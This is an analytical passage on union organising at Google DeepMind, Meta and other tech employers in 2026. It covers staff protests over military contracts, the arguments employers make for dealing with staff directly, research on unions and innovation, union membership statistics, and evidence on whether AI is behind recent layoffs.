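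Two months after Liguori's return, news outlets in Israel published leaked documents about Nimbus, which described a secret code that Google and Amazon would use to tip off Israel if a foreign authority ordered them to hand over Israeli data. Liguori also signed the employees' letter against classified military work. The day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, she stopped working by taking sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She formally resigned on 20 October 2026.

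Her objections go beyond what a union could put in a contract. Steinhorn reports that she was concerned about military systems that could kill people within seconds without enough human oversight, and a restored pledge might address that concern. But she also called the race to deploy AI agents in present-day society "a terrible idea" in her resignation letter, quoted by Biddle, so an ethics committee would probably not have persuaded her to stay.

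When she resigned, Liguori made public that DeepMind's contracts for researchers ban them from disparaging the company for life. She said she had looked into the other leading laboratories and found none with such a restrictive clause. She told Breese that she had been ready to lose her job over her activism, but "being sued by Google is different". Dozens of DeepMind employees joined a discussion group about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Google might not be able to enforce the clause, or might not try. One employee told the Washington Post that this hardly mattered, because the purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

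Google gave way at least in part. In the first week of November, an executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Breese treats this as a reversal, though Google's account makes it sound less like one. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the company says it does not hold former employees to the restriction and that new recruits now sign different contracts. Researchers on the older contracts wanted those changed too. By the start of December, Steinhorn was reporting that DeepMind planned to amend them retroactively.

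The case supports the argument about protection better than the argument about knowledge. Liguori told Breese that she knew nothing about Project Nimbus when she joined and became aware of its role in Gaza while away from work. Journalists with leaked documents uncovered much of what is publicly known about the contract. Staff who build a model may well be the first to see what it can do, but they do not necessarily see what a customer does with it, especially on a classified network. Freedom to speak is of limited use without that information. More openness about how customers use the products would help, and so would an ethics body with access to the contracts.

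Google made its concession without recognising a union, about two weeks after Liguori resigned. Publicity and pressure from colleagues were apparently enough. The employees who spoke to Steinhorn believe the bad press has also made management more hesitant towards the organisers.

But Liguori had to give up her job first, and she spoke out before she had any assurance that Google would not sue her. The promise that followed covers only people who have left, so it does not protect an engineer who wants to criticise a military contract and keep working at DeepMind. That is why the CWU's tech branch also included stronger protection for whistleblowers in the demands it published in May.

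## The case for dealing with staff directly, without a union

Google and Meta have said little in public against unions, and mostly describe the arrangements they already have and want to keep. When Google turned down recognition in May, it told Reuters that it valued its "constructive and direct dialogue" with employees. In November it told Kelly that its access agreement with Prospect built on established work with "internal employee representative groups". In September a Meta spokesperson told Kelly that the company's industrial relations team already worked with such groups in several countries and would approach Prospect "in the same way". Neither company has published a full argument for dealing with staff directly, so the fuller arguments come from employers' associations, consultants and economists.

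### Speed

A manager can act on a complaint the week they hear it, while a union first has to win recognition and then a contract. Meta let employees pause its recording software within weeks of their first flyers. The Alphabet Workers Union waited almost four years for its first contract.

The HR Policy Association, which represents large US employers and so has an interest in the matter, questioned whether unions can deliver in *AI, Economic Turmoil Could Pave the Way for Union Gains* (October 2025). It focused on the delay between organising workers and reaching a contract. At Starbucks, a union had organised almost 700 stores and 12,000 workers since 2021 without reaching a contract. Meanwhile, the company had decided to close dozens of stores, nearly 60 of them unionised.

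Microsoft is a harder case for unions, because it signed a neutrality agreement with the main US union federation in 2023. More than 3,500 of its Xbox workers had unionised by June 2026, but they still faced mass layoffs (IBTimes UK, *'They're Just Choosing Not to Protect Us'*, 2026).

Unions can fairly reply that an employer has to sign a contract too, so the long wait at Starbucks may reflect the company's resistance as much as the union's weakness. Before it had a contract, the Starbucks union also negotiated severance pay for workers at the closing stores, which is close to what the Google petition asks for. The Xbox case is better evidence for the employers because it suggests that even a union at a fairly friendly company may be unable to prevent layoffs. However, the organisers at Google have not promised to prevent them.

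DeepMind staff also dispute that they have much dialogue with management to preserve. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), one researcher says many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon agreement because Google never clearly told them. The closest thing to a response was an internal memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships, which did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement. Sofia Liguori told Bloomberg that the company responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. A former employee who resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

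John Chadfield of the CWU, who attended the first meeting about recognition, told WIRED that the meeting was "just a time-wasting exercise" and that negotiations had stalled. DeepMind denied this and said the two sides had agreed on how to define the group the unions wanted to represent. An employee read out a letter from colleagues that complained DeepMind had treated them as "a problem handed off to HR".

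Dealing with staff directly has produced quick results at these companies, but mostly after staff caused trouble in public, as they did over Meta's recording software and DeepMind's ban on criticism. Employers' advisers recognise the link between pressure and results. *The Tech Sector's Push And Pull* (2024), from LRI Online, a consultancy that works for employers, recommends helping staff feel at ease with new AI tools "so that a union doesn't swoop in".

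Chandrakanth Puligundla, a technical lead at the US retailer Albertsons, said in LeadDev's *The unions are (finally) coming for big tech* (2025) that he had worked at companies where staff seriously discussed a union after layoffs. They did not form one, but he said the discussion alone brought more openness about contracts, severance and working conditions. Direct talks may therefore work best where managers think a union is possible.

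### Jobs that keep changing

AI companies reorganise often. If a contract had defined the job of everyone Meta moved to its AI teams and required talks before any change, a competitor without a union might have acted first. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) sets out the economic version of this argument before testing it. Employee representatives usually have a right to information and consultation on job losses, safety and monitoring. A new technology can affect all of these, so consultation may greatly delay its introduction, and the firm may miss its opportunity.

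However, a contract can require notice, retraining or severance without fixing job descriptions or limiting managers' choice of technology. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a 2025 Eurofound study of European services unions, in which 20% reported an agreement on AI covering an organisation or a sector, and 42% were in talks. So bargaining over AI is possible, but most of these unions had not signed an agreement, which is consistent with the employers' complaint that bargaining is slow.

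The argument also leaves out the downside of speed for staff. Some of the people Meta moved ended up labelling data and resented it. A requirement to consult them would have slowed the company down, and they would have wanted that delay.

### Who should choose the customers

In a memo responding to protests over Google's Pentagon agreement, Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, argued that democracies would gain from "responsible technologies" if companies kept working with governments, including on national security. The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026) quotes the memo from the Financial Times. Nolan reported that Google also told staff it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so.

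One can take this argument further than Walker did. Voters choose a government, and legislators and courts can restrain it, but nobody elected the 1,200 people in DeepMind's London office to decide which tools the American armed forces may use. If staff at every supplier could forbid lawful uses of its products, a country's defence would depend partly on who happened to work at those companies. Managers also have to deal with the consequences of a refusal, as Anthropic's did.

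The staff would reply that they want a say over what their own company sells, and that companies often turn down lawful business. Google itself ruled out work on weapons from 2018 to 2025, and that did not deprive the United States of its elected government or its army. The appeal to democracy also gives little reason for managers rather than employees to choose the customers, since nobody elected the managers either. Managers get their authority from the company's owners, who appoint them and can remove them. That is a good reason for managers to have the last word, but they would still have it after recognizing a union, because a contract could limit military work only if they agreed to it.

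Another problem with relying on the law to set the limits is that it allows a good deal that many of Google's own employees oppose. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could in practice amount to mass surveillance. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, said that if Google's safeguards blocked a lawful use the government wanted, the company would have to remove them. Someone who accepts Walker's argument can say that Congress should change the law, but such uses remain lawful until it does.

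### Colleagues who disagree

A recognised union bargains for everyone in the unit, including people who voted against it. DeepMind's spokesperson told Nolan in May that there had been "no vote to unionize", which was true of the staff as a whole. The coming ballot might not fully resolve that complaint, because if turnout only just passed the half that the organisers mentioned to Steinhorn, a simple majority of about 300 people could secure recognition for all 1,200.

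This matters more when a union has political aims. Most employees would probably like better severance, but they may disagree deeply about a war. One DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that the company's contribution to Israel's actions in Gaza must end immediately, "as must harm to Iranians and human lives anywhere". A colleague who thinks democracies need the best military AI might welcome help with a pay dispute but not want this union to speak for them.

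It is hard to tell how many such colleagues there are. No DeepMind or Meta employee appears to have argued publicly against the union drives. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* recounts how its author asked many people, some of them senior and some outside the company, to act on military AI, and nearly all declined. By early May, Nolan reported, about 1,000 people had signed the letter against classified work, which is roughly one in 200 of Alphabet's staff. But some employees had never heard of the letter, and others may have been afraid to sign or not interested, so silence is poor evidence of support for either management or the union.

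Unions can reply that opponents get a vote and sometimes win, as they did at Rockstar in November. Anyone who joins can also argue for different demands. The right to refuse work on moral grounds would suit a divided office quite well, because an engineer who wanted to work on a military project could still do so. But a demand to end military contracts altogether would impose one group's view on everybody.

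### Pay and bureaucracy

Some engineers doubt unions because of pay rather than politics. An engineer sought by several companies can negotiate a high salary and a large share grant, and may fear that a union would replace such deals with a pay scale. *A Recent Study Says Unionized Companies Actually Pay Less*, an article in the pro-union magazine In These Times, compares this fear to an Ayn Rand novel, with the best workers quitting "rather than be dragged down by the slackers". The worry is reasonable at DeepMind, where the unions have asked to bargain over pay and the researchers could easily find other jobs.

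But a union contract can set minimum pay and let individuals negotiate above it, as Hollywood actors do. The organisers at Google and DeepMind have not made pay scales one of their main demands. They could reassure well-paid colleagues by promising not to seek a cap on individual pay.

Puligundla told LeadDev that a union might bring needless bureaucracy or slow decisions in a small start-up, or in a company whose founder is accessible and lets staff shape its direction. He considers such companies exceptions, and thinks the case for a union grows as a company's hierarchy becomes more rigid. His objection therefore has little force at Google or Meta, where an engineer cannot expect to settle a grievance directly with the founder. Kyle Sobko, who runs a Canadian medical equipment company, said he used to see unions as "a barrier to quick decisions" but changed his mind after staff talked to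 him about burnout and fair pay.

Trust in the founder may still matter at some larger laboratories. A DeepMind employee, giving an outsider's impression of a rival, told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff are unusually devoted to its co-founder and chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the company's mission, though some are becoming interested in organising.

In a 2024 survey of 1,900 tech employees by Blind, an anonymous discussion app for workers, 67% said they would be likely to join a union, according to LeadDev. The other third did not, and Blind's users may not be typical of the industry.

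### Research on innovation and new technology

Economists have two main reasons to expect unions to hold back innovation. Once a company has spent money on research, a union can demand a larger share of the gains. A company that expects this may invest less, which economists call the hold-up problem. Unions also tend to narrow pay differences, so the most inventive staff may leave for employers who will pay them more.

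The opposite argument is that people take more risks when they won't lose their jobs if a project fails. The Alphabet Workers Union makes much the same argument about guaranteed severance.

The best-known test supports the view that unions reduce innovation. Bradley, Kim and Tian (2017), in *Do Unions Affect Innovation?*, compared US companies where a union narrowly won an election with companies where it narrowly lost. The outcome of such a close vote is close to chance, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Three years later, the companies where the union had won produced 8.7% fewer patents, and citations to their patents, a rough measure of quality, were 12.5% lower. These companies also spent less on research, their inventors were less productive, and more of their innovative inventors left. Companies moved research away from states where unions had won.

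These effects are substantial, but they are hard to apply to an AI laboratory. The union members were mostly manual workers, and scientists and engineers in private companies rarely joined. The method measures what happens after close elections, not in workplaces where nearly everyone wants a union. Patents also miss much of what a software company invents.

The result also depended on the law. Bradley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect in "right-to-work" states, where a contract cannot oblige workers to join or pay a union. Britain does not allow compulsory membership either, so the result may be less relevant to DeepMind in London than to Google in California.

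Pay at these companies may weaken the effect further. Bradley and colleagues cite theoretical work by the economist Gustavo Manso, which finds that the contracts that best encourage innovation tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. They argue that unions provide job security but not rewards such as stock options. But many engineers at Google and Meta already own shares in their employer, so a union that added job security would bring them closer to the contracts Manso describes.

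Other studies of close elections cast some doubt on this explanation. DiNardo and Lee (2004) used the same method and, according to Bradley and colleagues' summary, found very little effect on business survival, output, productivity or wages. If unions barely raised wages, it is harder to believe that wage demands drained the research budget. Zhang, in *Managerial incentives and earnings management*, found that companies where a union narrowly won inflated their research expenses to report lower profits and bargain from a stronger position, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in research spending. *Do unions affect innovation in Italy?* (2018) found that unionised firms were more likely than others to file patents, though this is only a correlation, and innovative firms may differ in other ways.

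The evidence is more favorable to unions on adopting technology than on inventing it. Belloc and colleagues found that, among more than 20,000 European workplaces surveyed in 2019, those with a union or works council, an elected body that represents staff, used more robots and more advanced digital tools. To get closer to cause and effect, they then studied Italy, where workers gain the right to set up a representative body once a firm has more than 15 employees. Among firms close to that size, representation raised investment in digital tools by 6 percentage points and had no significant effect on robots. It was also associated with more training and more changes to how firms worked, but no change in employment.

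The results varied with the statistical method, and the Italian firms were far smaller than Google. The survey predates today's AI agents and covered digital tools such as data analytics and virtual reality. An Italian works body also has different powers from a British or American union that negotiates pay.

However, a 2019 German study by Genz and others, which Belloc and colleagues cite, found that works councils reduced the use of digital technology, except in workplaces where many people did physically demanding jobs. Workers there probably welcomed machines that took over heavy or unpleasant tasks. Software engineers don't do heavy work, and many enjoy the tasks that AI is taking over, so the employers' warning may apply more to them than the European average suggests.

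## How much organising there is

Union leaders and organisers describe rapid growth. Sean Fern, a software engineer and union member quoted in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, sees a "large groundswell" of tech workers organising. Mike Clancy, Prospect's general secretary, told Kelly that the access agreement with Google showed continued momentum across the UK industry. More tech workers are clearly campaigning, since staff at Meta, DeepMind, the Wikimedia Foundation and the Internet Archive all sought a union within one year. It is much less clear whether a larger share of tech workers belong to a union. The official figures run only to the end of 2025, and those for the United States show no rise.

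The numbers in the news count quite different things, and most are small next to the workforce they come from.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% at DeepMind | Votes by union members to seek recognition | Members who voted (number not published) | Unknown share of the 1,000 to 1,200 staff |
| 4,500 at Google | Petition signatures | About 205,000 Alphabet employees | 2.2% |
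| 1,800 at Meta | Petition signatures | About 80,000 employees before the May layoffs | A little over 2% |
| 1,400 in the Alphabet Workers Union | Members, including contractors' staff | About 205,000 Alphabet employees | Under 0.7% |
| 3,000 in Prospect's tech branch | Members | A UK tech workforce of at least a million | 0.3% at most |
| 8,400 at the University of California | IT staff in the bargaining unit | 6.5 million US computer workers | 0.13% |

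The Alphabet figures somewhat understate support in the United States, where the union does most of its organising, because they are shares of the company's worldwide staff. Only the University of California figure is for a recognised bargaining unit.

### The 98% vote at DeepMind

The CWU published neither its membership at DeepMind nor the turnout in the spring vote, so outsiders cannot work out how many people made up the 98%.

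A result that rounds to 98% needs at least about 40 voters, because a single vote against would be more than 2.5% of any smaller group. The actual number could be almost anything above that. If 120 members had all voted, 98% would be about 118 people, or a tenth of a 1,200-person office. If 600 had all voted, it would be 588, or nearly half. The vote shows that union members at DeepMind agreed with one another, which is unsurprising because they had all chosen to join.

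The CWU also said that "unprecedented numbers" of DeepMind employees had joined in previous months. This is probably true, but the office had so little history of union membership that a few dozen recruits might have been unprecedented.

An independent figure could come from the Central Arbitration Committee. One of its tests is whether at least 10% of the workers in a bargaining unit belong to the union, which at DeepMind would mean 100 to 120 people. Its *Validity decision* in a case at another employer describes how it checks this. In July 2026 the union in that case gave the committee a list of its members and a copy of its petition, and the employer gave it a list of workers. The DeepMind unions have presumably passed this test if their coming ballot follows an application to the committee, but they may not have had to if Google agreed to the ballot voluntarily.

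The vote at Rockstar in November shows why union members' opinions are a poor guide to those of the whole staff. The Rockstar Game Workers Union already had members at the company and, if recognised, would have become the largest recognised union in the UK games industry. The ballot was open to about 1,600 employees below director level, and Kerr reports that 1,544 of them voted, a turnout of 93.2%. They rejected recognition, and the high turnout means the union cannot blame apathy for its defeat. However, the vote overlapped with the launch of Grand Theft Auto VI, which may have made staff unusually well disposed towards the company, and Rockstar's workers had no dispute over military contracts like the one at DeepMind.

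### Union members in British tech

British tech unions had held "next to no sway" for decades, according to UKTN's *Could trade unions be gaining ground in the UK's tech industry?* (2025), but union leaders hoped that fears about AI and job security would bring a surge in membership.

Prospect is the more open of the two main unions about its numbers. *Tech Workers Survey, Autumn 2025* (2025) gives the union's Tech Workers Branch 3,000 members, and notes that estimates of the UK tech workforce vary but run into the millions. That count predates the access agreements with Meta and Google, which let Prospect approach about 12,000 people, four times the branch's membership. If one in ten of them joined, the branch would grow by 40%. Prospect does not appear to have published a later count, so it is too early to say whether the agreements are bringing in members.

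UTAW does not appear to publish a membership figure. Even a count of its members would need careful interpretation, because some early members may have moved from elsewhere in the CWU. Morning Star's *CWU opens new branch for expanding tech section* reported that the CWU already had members in the industry when it launched the branch. Yearly figures would be the simplest evidence of union growth in British tech, and UTAW could publish them without identifying anybody.

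### The University of California

CWA (2026) counts 8,400 IT workers in the University of California's bargaining unit, including the 2,100 who joined in May. The campaign therefore enlarged the group by a third, from about 6,300.

Some of the earlier members had been in the unit for a decade. Dan Russell, the president of the union's local branch, does desktop support and server administration. He says in Jacobin's *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* (2026) that his job joined the unit around 2016. Max Belasco, who helped organise the newcomers, had once been in the unit too. The university moved his work into a new job title outside it and called this a promotion. He accepted, and says he then lost contract protections, missed raises that his former colleagues received and paid more for healthcare. For Belasco, at least, the campaign won back coverage he had lost. Other employers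 could also shrink a bargaining unit by moving work into new job titles, without laying anyone off.

The 2,100 staff more likely showed their support by signing up than in an official election, though CWA and Jacobin both say they voted to join. The union filed with the state's labour board only on 21 May, a week before CWA published its account, which left little time for an election. Sign-ups can still be good evidence of majority support, but they are not a secret ballot like Rockstar's.

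CWA calls this the largest organising campaign in the history of the US tech industry. That is impressive for the union, but it also indicates how small earlier campaigns were, since the country has about 6.5 million computer workers.

### The official figures in the United States

In 2025, 3.7% of people in computer and mathematical occupations were union members, compared with 10.0% of all employees and 5.9% of those in the private sector, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). These figures come from a household survey, which is the best measure of union density, the share of workers who belong to a union. Some reports give 4.4% for computer workers, which also counts people who have not joined a union but whose jobs are covered by a union contract.

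The rate for computer workers was also 3.7% in 2024. Membership rose from 228,000 to 239,000, but the occupation grew by about 321,000 jobs. Unions needed almost 12,000 more members to keep their share steady, and they gained about 11,000. The share of computer workers with union representation fell from 4.7% to 4.4%.

The fall in representation and the rise in membership are so small that both could easily be chance, and two years are too few to establish a trend. The bureau asks about union membership in only a quarter of its monthly sample of about 60,000 households, and the federal government shutdown stopped it from collecting any data in October 2025.

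The same arithmetic explains why people disagree about whether American unions in general are growing. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions, points out that more workers had union representation in 2025 than in any year since 2009. *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025*, an analysis of the same data by another think tank, CEPR, looks mainly at union members' share of a growing workforce. The Economic Policy Institute adds that new businesses do not start with the unionisation rate of existing ones, because somebody has to organise them. This matters especially in tech, where a union could recruit steadily and its share could still fall as new companies open.

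Most of the 239,000 members probably do not work for companies like Google or Meta. In computer occupations, full-time union members earned a median of $1,665 a week in 2025, compared with $2,045 for non-members. Among all workers, members earned more than non-members, at $1,404 and $1,174. The most likely explanation is that unionised computer workers are concentrated in government, universities and older industries, which pay programmers less than the big tech companies do. Nearly a third of public-sector employees belong to a union, compared with 1.3% of those in professional and technical services, a category that includes many software firms. The bureau's comparison does not adjust for employer, location or experience, so it doesn't show that a union would lower an engineer's salary at Google.

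The national rate is also far too coarse to show what is happening at particular companies. The 2,100 newcomers at the University of California amount to about 0.03% of US computer workers. Even if everyone who signed the petitions at Google and Meta were a US computer worker and had joined a union, the rate would have risen by only a tenth of a percentage point. Raising it by a full point would take about 65,000 new members, or 31 campaigns the size of the university's. Union membership could therefore grow sharply at a few famous companies while the official rate stayed at 3.7%. But a flat rate is evidence against any claim that tech workers across the country were joining in large numbers by the end of 2025.

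Petitions for union elections would show new organising sooner than a household survey, but nobody appears to publish a count of those filed by US tech workers. Even a count based on the federal labour board's cases would miss University of California staff, who come under a state board, and every union that an employer recognises without an election.

### The official figures in Britain

The Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026) estimates that the number of employees in a union rose by 192,000 in 2025, to 6.6 million, and that their share of all employees rose from 22.0% to 22.4%. The TUC's *A record-breaking rise in trade union membership* calls this the largest annual increase since the current records began in 1995. About 60% of the new members were in the public sector. In the private sector, the share of employees in a union rose from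 11.7% to 12.1%, but it had been 21.4% in 1995.

There is little sign that tech workers contributed much to this. In information and communication, the official category closest to the tech industry, 25.5% of employees belonged to a union in 1995. The department found that only two industries had a higher density in 2025 than in 1995, retail and wholesale trade and a group of miscellaneous services. Density in information and communication has therefore not grown since 1995, and it has probably fallen a long way, as it has in the private sector generally. The department also named several industries where density rose between 2024 and 2025, but this was not one of them. Nigel Flanagan, a writer who wants unions to change how they recruit, responded to the latest figures in *Trade union growth* by arguing that unions still struggle to organise in new industries such as IT.

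Even a precise figure for this category would be a poor measure of union membership among software engineers, because the category includes telephone companies, broadcasters and publishers, some of which have had strong unions for decades. If a telephone company lost unionised engineers while a software firm's staff joined a union, the two changes could cancel out. The department also advises caution over short-term changes in detailed breakdowns, because fewer people have been answering the survey.

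Among British employees who earn at least £1,000 a week, 24.3% belong to a union, slightly more than the national average. In professional occupations the share is 33.9%. Good pay and professional status therefore do not rule out union membership, which weakens one common explanation for low membership in tech. But many of these people are teachers and health workers with long-established unions, so engineers might not join as readily.

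The department takes its annual figures from the last three months of the year. Its next set, which should appear in spring 2027, will be the first to cover anyone who joined because of this year's events at Meta and DeepMind. Prospect will have had only a few weeks to recruit at Google by then, and much of any growth from the new right of access would therefore not show up until 2028.

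## Whether AI is behind the layoffs and the heavier workloads

Staff at Meta and Google who want a union often blame AI for the layoffs and the extra work. Whether they are right depends partly on what "because of AI" means. A company may cut jobs because AI tools already do the work, because it expects they soon will, or because it wants the money for data centres. It may also cut jobs for an older reason, such as having hired too many people, and mention AI because that sounds better to investors.

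| How AI leads to the layoff | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| AI does the task | The tools already perform the work of the people who left, output holds up, and the company does not rehire or pass the work to contractors |
| The company expects AI to do the task | The cuts come before the tools are in use, and the company rehires or the remaining staff work longer if the tools disappoint |
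| Spending on data centres crowds out payroll | The cuts follow the investment budget and fall on all kinds of jobs, including those AI cannot do |
| AI is a respectable reason for other cuts | Weak sales, earlier overhiring or a reorganisation would explain the cuts, and similar companies that hardly use AI make them too |

Companies hold most of this evidence because they know what tools each team uses and how much it produces. Outsiders mainly have announcements and payroll records. One round of layoffs can also have several of these causes, since a company that is replacing some people with AI may also lay off others whose jobs it wanted to cut anyway.

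UTAW's complaint about Meta's "expensive bets" on AI refers to the data centres. Meta told investors in January 2026 that it planned $115 billion to $135 billion of capital spending for the year. If we guess that each of the 8,000 jobs it cut in May cost $400,000 a year, the company would save $3.2 billion, or less than 3% of that budget. The layoffs could therefore not have paid for the data centres. They could still have helped reassure investors about costs, because salary savings recur every year, while a company spreads the cost of a data centre over several years. This is hard to test from outside the company, and none of the employment studies below tests it.

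### The job cuts that employers attribute to AI

The most quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts the cuts employers announce. In November 2026 employers cited AI as a reason for 20,992 job cuts, 28% of the month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). From January to November they cited it for 142,393 cuts, 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. About two-thirds of the cuts Challenger has linked to AI since 2023 came in 2026.

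Across all industries, however, employers announced 692,510 cuts over the eleven months, 41% fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Much of that drop came from government, which had announced almost 300,000 cuts by the same point in 2025 and fewer than 24,000 in 2026. Without government, the fall was a little under a quarter. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts, up 16%, so tech workers are right that their industry has had a worse year than most.

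An employer's stated reason for layoffs doesn't prove what caused them, and Human Resources Director notes that Challenger does not verify causes. A company may exaggerate the role of AI to look efficient, or play it down to avoid bad publicity, so it isn't clear whether Challenger's count is too high or too low. Economists at DG Trésor, part of the French finance ministry, conclude that companies sometimes use AI as an excuse for redundancies they make for other reasons, but they do not estimate how often.

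The count also includes jobs that nobody has lost, because an announced cut may remove an unfilled or planned post, or may never take place (CME Group, 2026). The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble contributed to the November increase with a plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and gave AI as one of its reasons. Most of that reduction lies in the future, and the company can hardly know yet how much of the work AI will do, so the plan seems to reflect what it expects from AI more than work AI has already taken over.

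The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies too much from month to month to reflect changes in what AI can do. It was 38,579 in May, according to CME Group, but only 1,265 in October and then more than 16 times as many in November. A few large announcements probably explain most of the swing.

Even by employers' own account, AI was not the reason for every job cut in tech. Technology companies announced fewer than 7,000 cuts in total in November, so at least 14,000 of the cuts attributed to AI that month were in other industries. If all the year's other AI-attributed cuts had been in tech, about 50,000 of the industry's cuts, or 28%, would still have had some other reason. The true share is probably higher, because companies in other industries also cited AI in earlier months.

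The numbers are also small next to the whole US labour market. In early December, 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reported that new weekly claims for unemployment benefit had fallen to 181,000, the lowest since 1969. Even so, more people lost a job and claimed benefit in that one week than employers attributed to AI in eleven months. Hiring was weak, though. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that forecasters had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, yet unemployment fell to 4%. Layoffs and hiring can both be low at the same time, and studies of younger workers show much the same combination.

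In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast advise that employers planning to cut jobs because of AI should name the work that AI changes. This is a sensible test of an employer's explanation because it gives staff a claim they can check.

### Young workers in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of AI and jobs, uses records from the payroll company ADP rather than employers' explanations. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks.

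Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, it grew by about 10%. The study's headline figure of 19% compares these two changes. An occupation that went from 100 young workers to 89 has 19% fewer than the 110 it would have had if it had kept pace with the least exposed groups. The figure does not mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs.

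The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Workers over 25 showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI.

The study's findings don't fit the grievances at Meta and Google well. Many of the people who describe their fears to reporters are experienced staff, such as Dan Freedman at Google. The study suggests that AI has so far done the most harm to graduates whom these companies never hired. Those graduates belong to no bargaining unit and cannot sign an internal petition.

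It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, argued in *Looking for the Ladder* that the 2025 version of the study reflected the effect of a sharp rise in interest rates. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, and companies that had been expanding on cheap credit may have stopped recruiting junior staff first.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a fairly good reply to the argument that interest rates explain the gap. The gap kept widening long after rates peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. It remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Employment also fell mainly in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where people use it to assist their own work, a difference that interest rates alone would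 not explain.

But the researchers acknowledge that exposed and less exposed occupations had begun to diverge in some respects before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they control for the education an occupation requires, and that it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. They describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. A reasonable reading is that AI probably accounts for part of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

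### France, Canada and Sweden

In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in official records of people starting and leaving jobs in more than 1,500 occupations. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% after November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed, and the difference was much smaller for older workers.

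Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that this comes to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in the exposed occupations. AI cannot be responsible for all of them, because about a quarter would have been lost even if hiring in these occupations had fallen only as much as in the least exposed ones. That leaves at most around 55,000 attributable to AI and anything else that hit the exposed occupations harder.

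Young people also left permanent jobs less often, with departures falling by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. When hiring and departures both fall, the number of people in work can stay about the same. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* summary reports that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

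A Statistics Canada study reported in November 2026 found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring fell in jobs exposed to AI, but it also fell in jobs with little exposure. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that researchers linked the general decline in job advertisements in Sweden mainly to a weaker economy. They also found that younger people were having a harder time getting jobs in AI-related fields while employment among older workers rose.

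These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers measured different things. The American figure is for how many young people have jobs, while the French one is for how many new permanent contracts they sign. Hiring can fall by a quarter without employment falling as much if people stay in their jobs longer. The samples also differ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had few small firms and a disproportionate number of exposed occupations, and they followed only firms that stayed in the data throughout, whereas the French records come from the government.

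Conclusions about AI's effect on hiring depend on which jobs are compared. In France, hiring collapsed in jobs exposed to AI but also fell in the least exposed jobs, so AI and the economy may both be partly to blame. The Canadian finding is evidence against AI as the main cause of the youth hiring slump in Canada, but it does not rule out a smaller effect on top of a weak economy.

### Programmers

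AI could still be replacing workers in software, where AI tools are most useful, without this showing up in national averages. The French statistics office, INSEE (2026), reported in March that employment in computer programming had been falling in France and the United States over two years while the industry's value added, roughly the worth of what it produces, was rising. One would expect this if AI were doing part of the work. It is probably the best evidence in these studies for the first of the four explanations.

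Software firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic could also have let some go without producing less, so this evidence is not conclusive. Employment in the software industry also differs from employment in computer occupations, which rose in the US in 2025. Programmers may have moved from software firms to banks, hospitals and other employers, or the new jobs may have been in other kinds of computer work.

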